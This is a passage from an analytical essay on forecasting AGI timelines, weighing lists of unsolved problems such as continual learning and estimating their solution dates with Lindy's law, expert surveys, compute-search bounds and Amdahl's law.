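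They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover alternative routes, because the steps assume little beyond electrically powered transistors made in expensive factories. This is more convincing for hardware than for learning. They thought fast learning would require new ways to simulate tasks or practise them in parallel, and companies now train models on very large numbers of simulated tasks. A 40% chance of fast learning therefore looks low for software work, although many other jobs are much harder to simulate.

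They also say that they adjusted for earlier successes. In a world on track for AGI, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, but they also expect higher risks of regulation and war. They doubt that AI would speed up hardware progress much, because energy efficiency is approaching the physical limits of semiconductors. A critic could answer that chip design, robots and construction would benefit greatly from AI that learns faster than people, so success at the second step should raise the probabilities of the next three by more than they allow. Raising those three to 50%, 80% and 70% would bring the final estimate to 2.5%, about six times the original but still well below the judges' range.

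### Where the lists agree

Bouchard lists six unsolved problems. One is hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into nested smaller ones. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. AI would also have to learn from video, which, unlike text, has no natural units such as words, and keep learning after deployment. It would need to learn from far fewer examples (data efficiency), handle situations unlike its training data (generalisation), and make mistakes as rarely as people do (reliability). Bouchard thinks LLMs have made no progress on any of these.

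Other well-known lists are shorter. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025, wrote a paper in March 2026 with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik on why AI systems stop learning once companies deploy them. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026), they want systems that learn by both observation and action and have a third component that decides when to use each.

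Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change to the algorithms behind LLMs. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) quotes him as saying the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

| Forecaster | What current models lack | Stated outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard | All six items | AGI very unlikely within five to ten years |
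| Patel | Continual learning and data efficiency | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Karpathy | Continual learning | A few major papers from a solution |
| Sutskever | Generalisation and continual learning | 100 times more scale would help but not transform AI |
| LeCun | Learning after deployment, from observation and action | Scaling LLMs alone won't reach human level |

All five, along with Hassabis, who also lists continual learning as an unsolved problem, think that models learn worse than people do. But they disagree widely about how long a fix will take. Patel agrees with much of Bouchard's diagnosis but still expects superintelligence within about four years. Karpathy also sounds more excited in his latest comments than his talk of missing papers might suggest. In October 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reported him saying that advanced AI lets a small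 group of professionals do in weeks what used to take experts years.

Three of Bouchard's items (continual learning, data efficiency and generalisation) could turn out to be one problem. A model that generalised as well as a person would need fewer examples, and a model that needed few examples could learn a job from one employer's feedback. If one discovery solved all three, the list would have four independent items, and the chance of solving them all, at 60% each, would be 13% instead of 4.7%.

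The agreement is also weaker evidence than five independent diagnoses would be, because Patel's essays and interviews made continual learning a popular topic, and Sutskever agreed with him about it on Patel's podcast. Sutskever runs a company that is betting on new research. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (July 2026) found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and attributed much of the doubt to a hunch that such a crude method can't produce superintelligence.

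### What stops a model from learning on the job

Continual learning is on most of the lists, so it is a good item to test. Training a model on something new changes its weights, and if the new training leaves out an old task, nothing keeps the weights suited to that task.

This can happen in a model with only two weights, a and b. Suppose it answers question A with a + b and question B with a alone, and the right answers are 2 and 3. With both weights at 1, it gets A right. Training on B alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because the answer to B doesn't depend on b. The model now gets B right but answers A with 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both correctly, and training that alternates between the two questions would find them.

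Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. As Transformer explains, people avoid it partly because the brain has several learning systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and with little overlap between them, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

Companies therefore train a model in large, carefully planned stages and freeze its weights before release. Freezing the weights also protects against malicious users, who could teach the model to be racist if every conversation changed them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests may no longer be valid once a model has learned something new.

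Developers can add knowledge to a model in several ways without solving the problem. They can mix old examples with new ones, as in the two-question case, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. A deployed model can also look things up in a database, read notes from earlier sessions, or take a large amount of text into its context window, the input it can use at one time.

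In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) argues that his field spent too long on forgetting. Most experiments used small models, and larger ones forget less, partly because their training updates for different tasks overlap less. Pre-training also reduces forgetting, and this benefit increases with model size. When a model seems to have lost a skill, much of the knowledge often remains, and retraining the output layers can bring the skill back. Lampinen also points out that LLMs go through several very different stages of training, which couldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

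Transformer is less reassuring, and cites some evidence that larger LLMs may forget more. Lampinen's argument shows that a company can train a model in a few large stages without disastrous forgetting. It is weaker evidence that a model can safely take in thousands of small updates from daily work, where nobody has chosen the data or mixed in old examples.

He thinks the main problem now is that models don't build on what they learn as well as people do. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may also come to understand the old ones better. A language model can often pick up a new task from its context, but researchers have no general method for carrying that knowledge into later tasks.

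### Whether AGI needs it

Patel (2025) argued that continual learning is a serious bottleneck, drawing on more than a hundred hours of trying to automate parts of his podcast production. He gave models tasks that should have suited them, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated their work five out of ten. A model would improve as he corrected it but lose what it had learned when the session ended, whereas his human editors kept improving for months.

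To explain why written instructions don't solve this, he imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. At the first mistake, she sends the student away and writes down what went wrong for the next student. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, and he thinks users are trying to teach LLMs the same way. He estimated that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

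The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because so much of playing the instrument can't be put into words. Many office jobs depend more on facts that someone could write down. But office work also includes small local skills, and Patel later gave a better example of these. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel's point was that employers who hire a person don't have to build a training programme for every such small task in every laboratory.

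Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay that AI and human learning differ in degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles RL. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each attempt, but it is improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that models usually failed for other reasons. They couldn't yet match what a person does in three hours of independent software work, so learning over six months wasn't their main obstacle.

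Models now complete much longer tasks than they did then, which makes this last reply less useful. The growth in time horizons also suggests a way to estimate how long models would need to make up for people's experience on the job. If METR's horizons are ten times too long for experts in the work, as Naam thinks possible, models would need 3.3 more doublings, or a little over a year if horizons double every four months. But this estimate treats experience as a fixed head start, and Patel argues that people keep getting better.

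In his 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei argued that AGI may not need continual learning. Broad training already gives models far more knowledge than any person has, and they can learn from whatever is in their context. He expected the two together to get models most of the way to his "country of geniuses", and thought they might be enough. His main evidence was coding, where a model can read a company's code straight into its context, while a new engineer may take six months to understand it. He said that models' lack of experience at a company was not among users' main complaints.

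Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written memory, and few jobs have anything like it. Amodei answered that coding still shows a model can sometimes get everything it needs from its context. Coding does show that some skilled work doesn't require updating the model's weights, but it is close to the best case for working without such updates.

For other jobs, it matters how much experience fits into a model's context. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of full-time work would involve about 2 million words. Transformer reported in January 2026 that several models had context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens (words or parts of words), so the language from those six months would nearly fit. But Patel's figures imply that everything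 a person sees and hears comes to at least 50 times as much as the language alone, which would raise the total to 100 million tokens or more.

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take a little over a year. But that pace doesn't seem to have lasted at the top end, because the context windows Transformer described in January 2026 were no longer than the one in Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Patel told Amodei that people see models get worse when their contexts are very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem and said that companies can train models on longer inputs.

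A larger context window wouldn't guarantee learning. A person could read a complete record of someone else's six months as a video editor and still edit badly. The model has to work out from the record what the employer likes and then apply it to new material, and Lampinen has doubts about how well models build on earlier learning.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continual learning is a distraction. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that it doesn't matter for the path AI is already on. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than an improved LLM. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it draws researchers away from more useful work. *Transformer* quotes him as saying that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from how people learn.

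Lambert's reply depends partly on what he means by AGI. He thinks we already have it, so continual learning can't be necessary for it. But if AGI has to do nearly all intellectual work competently, it must handle jobs in which people need months of experience. It would then need some way to get the benefits of that experience, even if its weights never change.

### Whether anyone solved it in 2026

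Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, later predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In December 2025, Patel predicted that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He thought it would count as progress, but that human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years.

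Much of the excitement came from Google. Its Titans design, published in December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it encounters surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. In November 2025, Google published Nested Learning, in which some layers change quickly to absorb new information and others change slowly to protect old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks.

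Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning probably just made models forget a little less. People still had to prepare its training data. He said that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it faced, and add what it learned without losing old memories. Google hadn't tested whether HOPE could acquire new skills in the real world. HOPE also had at most 1.3 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Even the paper's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that his method would be enough.

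Work in 2026 was still mostly proposals and partial results. LeCun and his co-authors described a framework in March. In May, Lampinen listed several promising ways to move knowledge from a model's context into its weights, such as training it to give the same answers without the context, but didn't know whether they would be enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with his and Javed's methods. They were aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning but had not built it.

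Substitutes made clearer progress. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that earlier models paid too much attention to stored notes, and that Kimi K2.5, an open model from China, still brought up an irrelevant note about an apple whenever it could, while Claude ignored it. Models were also getting better at finding information in long inputs.

Douglas's prediction therefore seems to have failed, judging by public evidence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from late November 2026, Patel still said that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His own prediction is harder to score because the result depends on whether better memory features count as continual learning. In early 2026, Amodei estimated that there was a good chance of a solution within a year or two, a period that ends in early 2028.

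Patel kept continual learning on his list, but he seems to have become more willing to believe that AI could help solve it. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers could work out the algorithm for AGI while lacking the learning abilities of a child. Less than a year later, in an essay about recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), he expected superintelligence by 2030.

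One of the writers of AI 2027 had made this case in reply to his 2025 essay. That writer expected AI coders to speed up research so much that improvements that seemed due in 2032 would arrive in 2028. If that is right, human researchers don't have to solve every problem on a list themselves. The forecaster also needs to know which problems can stay unsolved without preventing AI from working on the rest.

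### Four ways for a problem to stop mattering

AGI may not have to wait for researchers to solve every problem on a list. Larger models may reduce a problem, a substitute may do the same job as a solution, or AGI may turn out not to require one. Forecasters who work from such a list usually assume that each problem will hold up AGI until researchers solve it.

| What happens to the problem | Example | What to look for in advance |
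|---|---|---|
| Researchers solve it directly | Reasoning through hard mathematics and code, after RL on checkable problems | A small system that already does it and improves with size |
| Larger models reduce it | Forgetting between stages of training | A gap that shrinks with size and can shrink far enough |
| A substitute does the job | Notes and long contexts in place of changing weights | Results that keep improving when people rely on the substitute |
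| The goal doesn't require it | Human-level data efficiency, for very common tasks | Systems that already do the work without it |

These examples may not hold for other kinds of work. Longer contexts may be a poor substitute in jobs that depend on sights and sounds, and biology may require solving a problem that coding does not.

These possibilities change the calculation, because a problem stops blocking AGI if any of them happens. Suppose each of six independent problems has a 60% chance of a direct solution and, separately, a 30% chance of becoming avoidable in some other way. The chance that a given problem no longer blocks AGI is

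1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 72%

The chance for all six is 0.72⁶, or 14%, three times the original answer. A forecaster who asks only when researchers will solve each problem will therefore expect AGI too late.

We can sometimes tell in advance which of these to expect, as with data efficiency. Patel estimates in the data essay that a person encounters about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while the largest models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, a nearly millionfold difference. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so one might hope that scaling will eventually close the gap.

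DeepMind's scaling law, with its separate terms for model size (A/N^α) and data (B/D^β), implies that it won't. With the best split of a fixed compute budget, the size term is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. The developer could then use less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

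With DeepMind's values for α and β, this comes to about 8.5. Patel gives a factor of about 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. Larger versions of the same model can't close a gap of thousands or more, but a new method could do better, because the law applies only to one kind of design and training.

AGI may not require human-level data efficiency. A company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions, so even extremely inefficient training can be worthwhile. Patel accepts this argument for common office tasks, but it is weaker for tasks that are rare or hard to practise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he notes that a thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept practising on its checkout page. Companies have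 to build imitation websites instead, which takes a lot of work.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considered the objection that AI would need millions of examples from every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concluded that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but probably wouldn't stop it. Data efficiency may therefore affect when AGI arrives without being strictly necessary for it. A list of problems that must be solved before AGI leaves out this possibility.

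### How to tell in advance

People can disagree about whether AGI requires solving a problem, or even whether anyone has solved it, because they define the problem differently. If continual learning means that a model's weights keep changing after deployment, notes and long contexts don't solve it. If it means that a system keeps getting better at its job, they might. AGI could arrive without the mechanism of changing weights, but an AI doing nearly all intellectual work would need to keep getting better at its job.

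Bouchard's claim that LLMs have made no progress also depends on this choice. LLMs may lack the kind of hierarchical planning system Bouchard has in mind, but they now complete software tasks that take people many hours, which is hard to do without breaking the tasks into smaller parts. The 80% time horizon has also risen, so reliability has improved on at least some tasks. A forecaster who looks only for a particular mechanism could miss this kind of progress until AGI arrived.

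Defining the problem by its result also makes it testable. An employer could give an AI system the same kind of work for six months, let it keep notes, and compare its first and last month with those of a new employee. If the system kept improving as the person did, AGI wouldn't need to update its weights to do that job. If it levelled off after two weeks while the person continued to improve, notes would have failed as a substitute for updating the weights. The job of Patel's video editor is a good candidate because Patel can judge the work himself, though the result for one job wouldn't necessarily hold for all the others.

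Testing every item still wouldn't show that the list was complete. Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI still couldn't do most knowledge work, even though researchers kept solving the problems people had thought would be enough to solve, including general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning. This matches Mateusz's comparison to whack-a-mole, in which new shortcomings appear as old ones disappear. A forecast will be too early if the list omits a problem that has to be solved and too late if it includes one that doesn't, and nobody knows which error is larger on the current lists.

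## Estimating how long an unsolved problem will take

Forecasting AGI from a list of unsolved problems requires a date, or at least a probability, for solving each one, and there is often no trend to extrapolate. Instead, Alexander looks at how long people have already waited for a solution, Hanson asked experts how far their fields had come, and Erdil estimates how much computing it might take to find a solution.

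### Counting the years so far

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule that if we know nothing else about how long something will last, our median guess should be that it will last as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he imagines a visitor at a geyser, where a sign gives the time of the last eruption. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, because the visitor would have arrived at the very end of a long cycle. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

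The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a problem takes T years from the first attempts to the solution, and a of those years have passed. If we have no idea how far through the wait we are, the fraction that has passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Solving the problem within another t years means that T is at most a + t, so a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is

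P = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally big advance within three years is 3/12, or 25%, the figure in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. The chance of one within nine years is 50%, but the wait still has a 10% chance of lasting more than 81 years.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same formula another way. Laplace's rule gives the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(n + 2) after S successes in n trials. When people are waiting for an event, it isn't clear what counts as a trial. After a decade without an earthquake, the rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next decade if each decade is a trial, but 48% if each year is. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%, the value of t/(a + t) when a and t are both ten years.

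Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is too optimistic when people have only recently started waiting and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Davidson found this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* when he applied Laplace's rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Counting from 1956, when AI became a field, he got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that someone in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year.

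Davidson preferred a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based partly on how often serious scientific fields succeed in building the ambitious technologies they aim for. If the first-year chance is 1 in m, the formula in his simplest version becomes

P = t/(a + t + m − 1)

This is the same as assuming that people had already failed for another m − 1 years. With m = 300, 64 years of failure by 2020 and 16 more years to try, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. After he allowed for growth in research and computing, his central estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

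The same correction lowers Alexander's 25%. If the chance of another advance as big as the LLM was 1 in 10 in the first year, the chance of one within the next three years is 14%. If it was 1 in 50, the chance is 5%. Such advances must be more common than AGI, so 1 in 10 is not unreasonable. On Alexander's list of landmarks, the transformer came only seven years after deep learning, though deep learning came 43 years after the landmark before it, the multi-layer perceptron.

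The geyser argument also depends on the visitor arriving at a random moment. People are asking about the next paradigm now because the last one was so successful, so they are probably asking early in the wait. That would make the remaining wait longer than the formula's estimate.

### When to start the clock

The choice of starting year can matter even more.

| Counting from | Years so far | Chance within 3 years | Time to a 25% chance |
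|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 3 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 5 years |
| Forgetting in neural networks, 1989 | 37 | 8% | 12 years |
| The start of AI as a field, 1956 | 70 | 4% | 23 years |

These rows describe different events. Alexander is estimating the wait for any advance as big as the LLM, so he restarts the count whenever one arrives. Continual learning is a specific problem that nobody has solved since researchers described forgetting in neural networks in 1989. Someone who thinks AGI has to wait for continual learning should therefore use the 1989 row, not the 25% from the transformer row.

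Counting years makes sense only if each year brings roughly equal progress. Far more people work on AI now than in 1989, so one could count the amount of research done instead. Davidson assumed the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036. If it had grown at that rate all along, the formula would give a 27% chance within three years when counting research since 1989, and 38% when counting since 2017. The choice of starting year would matter much less than when counting years, because most of the research since 1989 would have been recent.

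Alexander suggests that later advances are harder to find but that the growing number of researchers makes up for it, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He expects AI progress to be faster than this, because the number of researchers is growing unusually fast and AI will start to help. But if harder problems do cancel out the extra researchers, counting years is the right method, and the low figure for continual learning still holds.

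Mathematics provides a rough check on the formula's implication that a problem's chance of being solved in a given year falls as the problem ages. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected well-known conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved. The share still open fell by half about every 117 years. On these figures, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. Each open conjecture has about a 2% chance of being resolved within three years and a 25% chance within 49 years.

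Bergal lists several biases, including that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that conjectures may become famous because they are hard. There are also few data points for the longest waits. Few mathematical conjectures have received nearly as much money as companies now spend on AI, and a conjecture needs a complete proof, while an AI method only has to work. The 2% figure is therefore probably too low for continual learning, but clever people can still work on a well-defined problem for generations.

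### Asking how much of the work is done

Hanson reached his estimate of a century or more by asking how far AI had come in twenty years, compared with how far it had to go. He kept collecting answers until 2017. Melanie Mitchell told him that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human ability. Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, and Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Hanson asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier, so that respondents couldn't redefine it around what had since gone well.

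AI Impacts turned these answers into dates by dividing twenty years by the fraction completed and subtracting the time already passed. An answer of 5% in 2012 implied 400 years in total, with 372 remaining in 2020. The median answer among Hanson's experts was also 5%, which implied that human-level AI would arrive in 2392. Cardie's 20% implied that language processing would reach human level in about 2093, while Hall's answer implied a wait of almost two thousand years or more.

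AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level, which is a questionable choice. The slowest subfield would determine the date if AGI needs every subfield, but the fastest would matter much more if a general method developed in one subfield can take over the others. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills, which would explain why they give much earlier dates when asked directly.

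The choice of experts matters too. Open Philanthropy pointed out that Hanson had no objective criteria for picking his experts and used whomever he happened to ask, about fifteen people. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the answers of researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while those of researchers with at least ten years implied 86. The 142-year figure for the most experienced group came from only eight people. When the same survey asked everyone directly for a date, the median was 36 years away, the same as the fractions implied. So asking about fractions doesn't always produce estimates of centuries, and much of the difference came from who answered.

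A deeper problem with the long estimates is the amount of computing they imply. In 2021, critics of the method calculated how much would be available after another 372 years at the old rate. If the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year and computing becomes ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, the computing available for one training run grows by a factor of about 10⁵³. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so on that estimate human-level AI would take about 10⁷⁶. Erdil's upper limit for the evolutionary search that produced the human brain is 10⁴⁵.

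Nobody, including the critics, expects chips to improve for that long. The critics' point was that a field made its "5% in twenty years" while its computing power grew about a thousandfold. Covering the other 95% at the same rate would take nineteen more such periods, each with another thousandfold growth, and it is hard to believe that AGI needs so much more computing power than evolution did.

The experts may have been right that they had come 5% of the way, and Hanson may have been wrong to assume that progress would continue at the same rate. Suppose someone has $1,000 that grows by 10% a year and wants $1 million. After 48 years they have about $100,000, a tenth of the goal. If they kept gaining the same average number of dollars each year, they would need another 432 years, but with 10% growth they will get there in 24. If AI abilities grow in a similar way, the last 90% of the progress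 could take less time than the first 10%. Evolution may be an example. More than 99% of the time it took to produce humans had passed when chimpanzees appeared, yet few people would say that a chimpanzee-level AI was 99% of the way to AGI.

Someone who follows Bouchard could reply that AI isn't held back by computing power. If researchers wouldn't know how to build AGI even with unlimited computers, the absurdly large number has no bearing on when they will find out. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he has suggested that better algorithms mostly come from better hardware, which lets researchers try more ideas. But even someone who rejects that view would need a reason to expect ideas to arrive at a steady rate while the number of researchers grows.

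Asking researchers directly avoids extrapolating from a straight line, but their answers are unstable. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The median forecast for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task was 2047, assuming that science continues without disruption. A year earlier, it had been 2060. ChatGPT was released between the surveys and evidently made the goal feel closer, although computers had not made 13 years' worth of progress in that time.

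### How much searching it might take

Erdil lists the resources that the human brain uses and checks which ones AI companies already have, rather than asking people how close the goal feels. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Companies began using more operations than that to train a model around 2023, and for most tasks they also have at least as much data as a person sees.

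They lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil thinks the algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Finding it should take much less than 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit based on how much useful computation evolution could physically have done.

That leaves an enormous range. Erdil puts the computing that people had spent on AI by March 2025 at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and he treats every tenfold increase between there and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the one that produces the right algorithm. The chance of finding it is then

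P = log₁₀(growth in total computing) / (45 − log₁₀(total so far))

Erdil expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which is three tenfold increases. Starting from 10³⁰, there are fifteen tenfold increases to cover, so the chance is 3/15, or 20%. Starting from 10²⁶, there are nineteen, so the chance is 3/19, or 16%. He halved the 20% to allow for mistakes in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he said the true figure should be significantly higher, because a company can make up for a worse algorithm with more training than any person gets.

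Because the estimate uses logarithms, some large errors barely change it. Most AI computing goes into training and running existing designs, which arguably isn't a search for new algorithms. If only 1% of it counts as one, the starting point falls from 10³⁰ to 10²⁸, but the chance falls only from 20% to 18%. The upper limit matters more, since the chance would be 30% with a limit of 10⁴⁰ and 10% with a limit of 10⁶⁰. Evolution may also have been lucky. We could only ask this question on a planet where it succeeded, so its success here doesn't show that such a search usually works.

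The estimate also depends on computing growing very fast. A thousandfold increase by the end of 2030 means more than tripling every year, which adds about 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a solution each year. If growth then slowed to 40% a year, the annual gain would be only about one point. Erdil's method therefore gives an unusually good chance of a solution in the next few years, and a long wait if none comes. Alexander's formula gives a similar pattern, but because each year without a solution counts as evidence that the problem is hard.

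Erdil estimated the size of the search for everything that makes the human brain effective. Solving a single item on Bouchard's list might take far less search. For example, mice and honeybees learn throughout their lives, so evolution produced some form of continual learning long before humans. But their form of it might not work in an LLM, and nobody has estimated how much of the search went into continual learning.

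### When to extrapolate and when to start from the brain

When AI can't do a task at all or does it very poorly, Erdil would reason from first principles, starting from the computing, data and algorithms the task requires. For tasks AI already does passably, he would extrapolate instead. He thinks most of AI's future economic value will come from the tasks it can't yet do.

Deciding which group a task belongs to takes some judgement. In spring 2026, models clearly couldn't do ARC-AGI-3, so under the rule forecasters would not have extended their scores, and the jump that followed supports the rule. Continual learning is harder to classify. AI can barely change its own weights safely after deployment, so forecasters can only reason about that ability from first principles. But AI already gets somewhat better at a job by using notes, and someone could start measuring a trend in that improvement.

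Forecasters can also reason from first principles about which tasks AI will master next. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has much more data than people and the human brain's algorithms have the least advantage. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but scientific reasoning had very little time to evolve, so he predicted in March 2025 that it would be easier to automate than many economists thought.

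Developments in mathematics have since fit Erdil's prediction. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its then unreleased model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models were dramatically changing how mathematicians do research. These results are weaker support for Erdil's prediction about science as a whole, because computers can often check answers in mathematics.

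### Whether AI shortens the wait

The rate at which mathematicians resolved conjectures over the past few centuries is a poor guide to the next decade if AI now does part of the work. AI may speed up AI research in the same way, and every estimate so far would then be too pessimistic, though by very different amounts. In Erdil's method, if research ran at twice its present pace from now on, the same amount of computing would do twice as much searching.

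| Estimate | Present pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| New paradigm within 3 years, counting from 2017 | 25% | 40% |
| Continual learning within 3 years, counting from 1989 | 8% | 14% |
| A typical famous conjecture within 3 years | 2% | 3.5% |
| The brain's algorithm after a thousandfold rise in computing | 20% | 22% |

Doubling the pace helps a lot if progress depends on people's working time, but barely helps if it depends on searching an enormous number of possibilities. Searching ten times as many possibilities in the same time takes more than three doublings.

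The evidence so far suggests a modest speed-up. Naam's report that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 is the strongest sign, but it is unclear how much of that came from AI and how much from extra spending. Something can still be learned from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

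1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if AI does half the work instantly, the project only goes twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. For AI to account for the whole 1.9-fold increase, it would have to remove at least 47% of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% to 46% of the two-to-eight-hour tasks researchers gave them, and those percentages exclude any work researchers didn't hand over. It would therefore be surprising if AI explained the whole increase, unless it also let researchers do useful work they would otherwise have skipped.

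The *AI 2027* forecast depends on much larger speed-ups. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* sets out the forecast's estimates of how long each stage after the superhuman coder would take people without AI help or more computing power, and how much AI would accelerate it. The last column below shows what happens if 10% of the work stays at human speed, which limits research to at most ten times its normal pace.

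| Stage | Without AI | Speed-up at the start | Time with AI | Time if the limit is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To an AI better than the best human AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months | 8 months |
| To an AI vastly better than that researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months | 23 months |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months | 9.5 years |
| **Total** | **117 years** | | **22 months** | **12 years** |

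Adding up medians gives only a rough estimate, and AI 2027's own stages are shorter because the speed-up keeps growing within each one. But the comparison shows how much depends on the last few per cent of the work. To make research 250 times faster, AI has to take over at least 99.6% of it. The essay argues that AI research includes many different jobs, such as cleaning data, designing tests and judging answers that have no clear standard, and that some will be much harder to automate than others.

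AI 2027 anticipated this. It argues that even if running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI can't speed that up, research could still more than double its pace if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would learn more from each one. The essay replies that this works for one bottleneck but not for dozens, and that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late. METR's and Kirgis's tests, in which models did the engineering but struggled to judge what was worth doing, support the second point.

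In the discussion that followed, the writer conceded that the objection rested largely on a misunderstanding. One defender of AI 2027 explained that an AI researcher at the 25-fold stage would probably have to match the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. Amdahl's law would limit such a system much less, since little work would remain for people. But this definition also makes the 25-fold stage harder to reach. An AI that can do nearly everything is harder to build than one that can write code, so 3.4 years of human work may not be enough to get from one to the other.

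The same discussion raised a more durable limit, which is the supply of chips for experiments. A billion copies of the best mathematicians could transform pure mathematics overnight, because they would need little more than time to think. AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and adding researchers doesn't give them more chips to train on. If experiments limit the pace of progress, AI can shorten the wait mainly by wasting fewer experiments. Even a tenfold improvement would cover only one more of the fifteen tenfold increases in Erdil's estimate, which raises the chance by about seven percentage points.

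### What happens after the breakthrough

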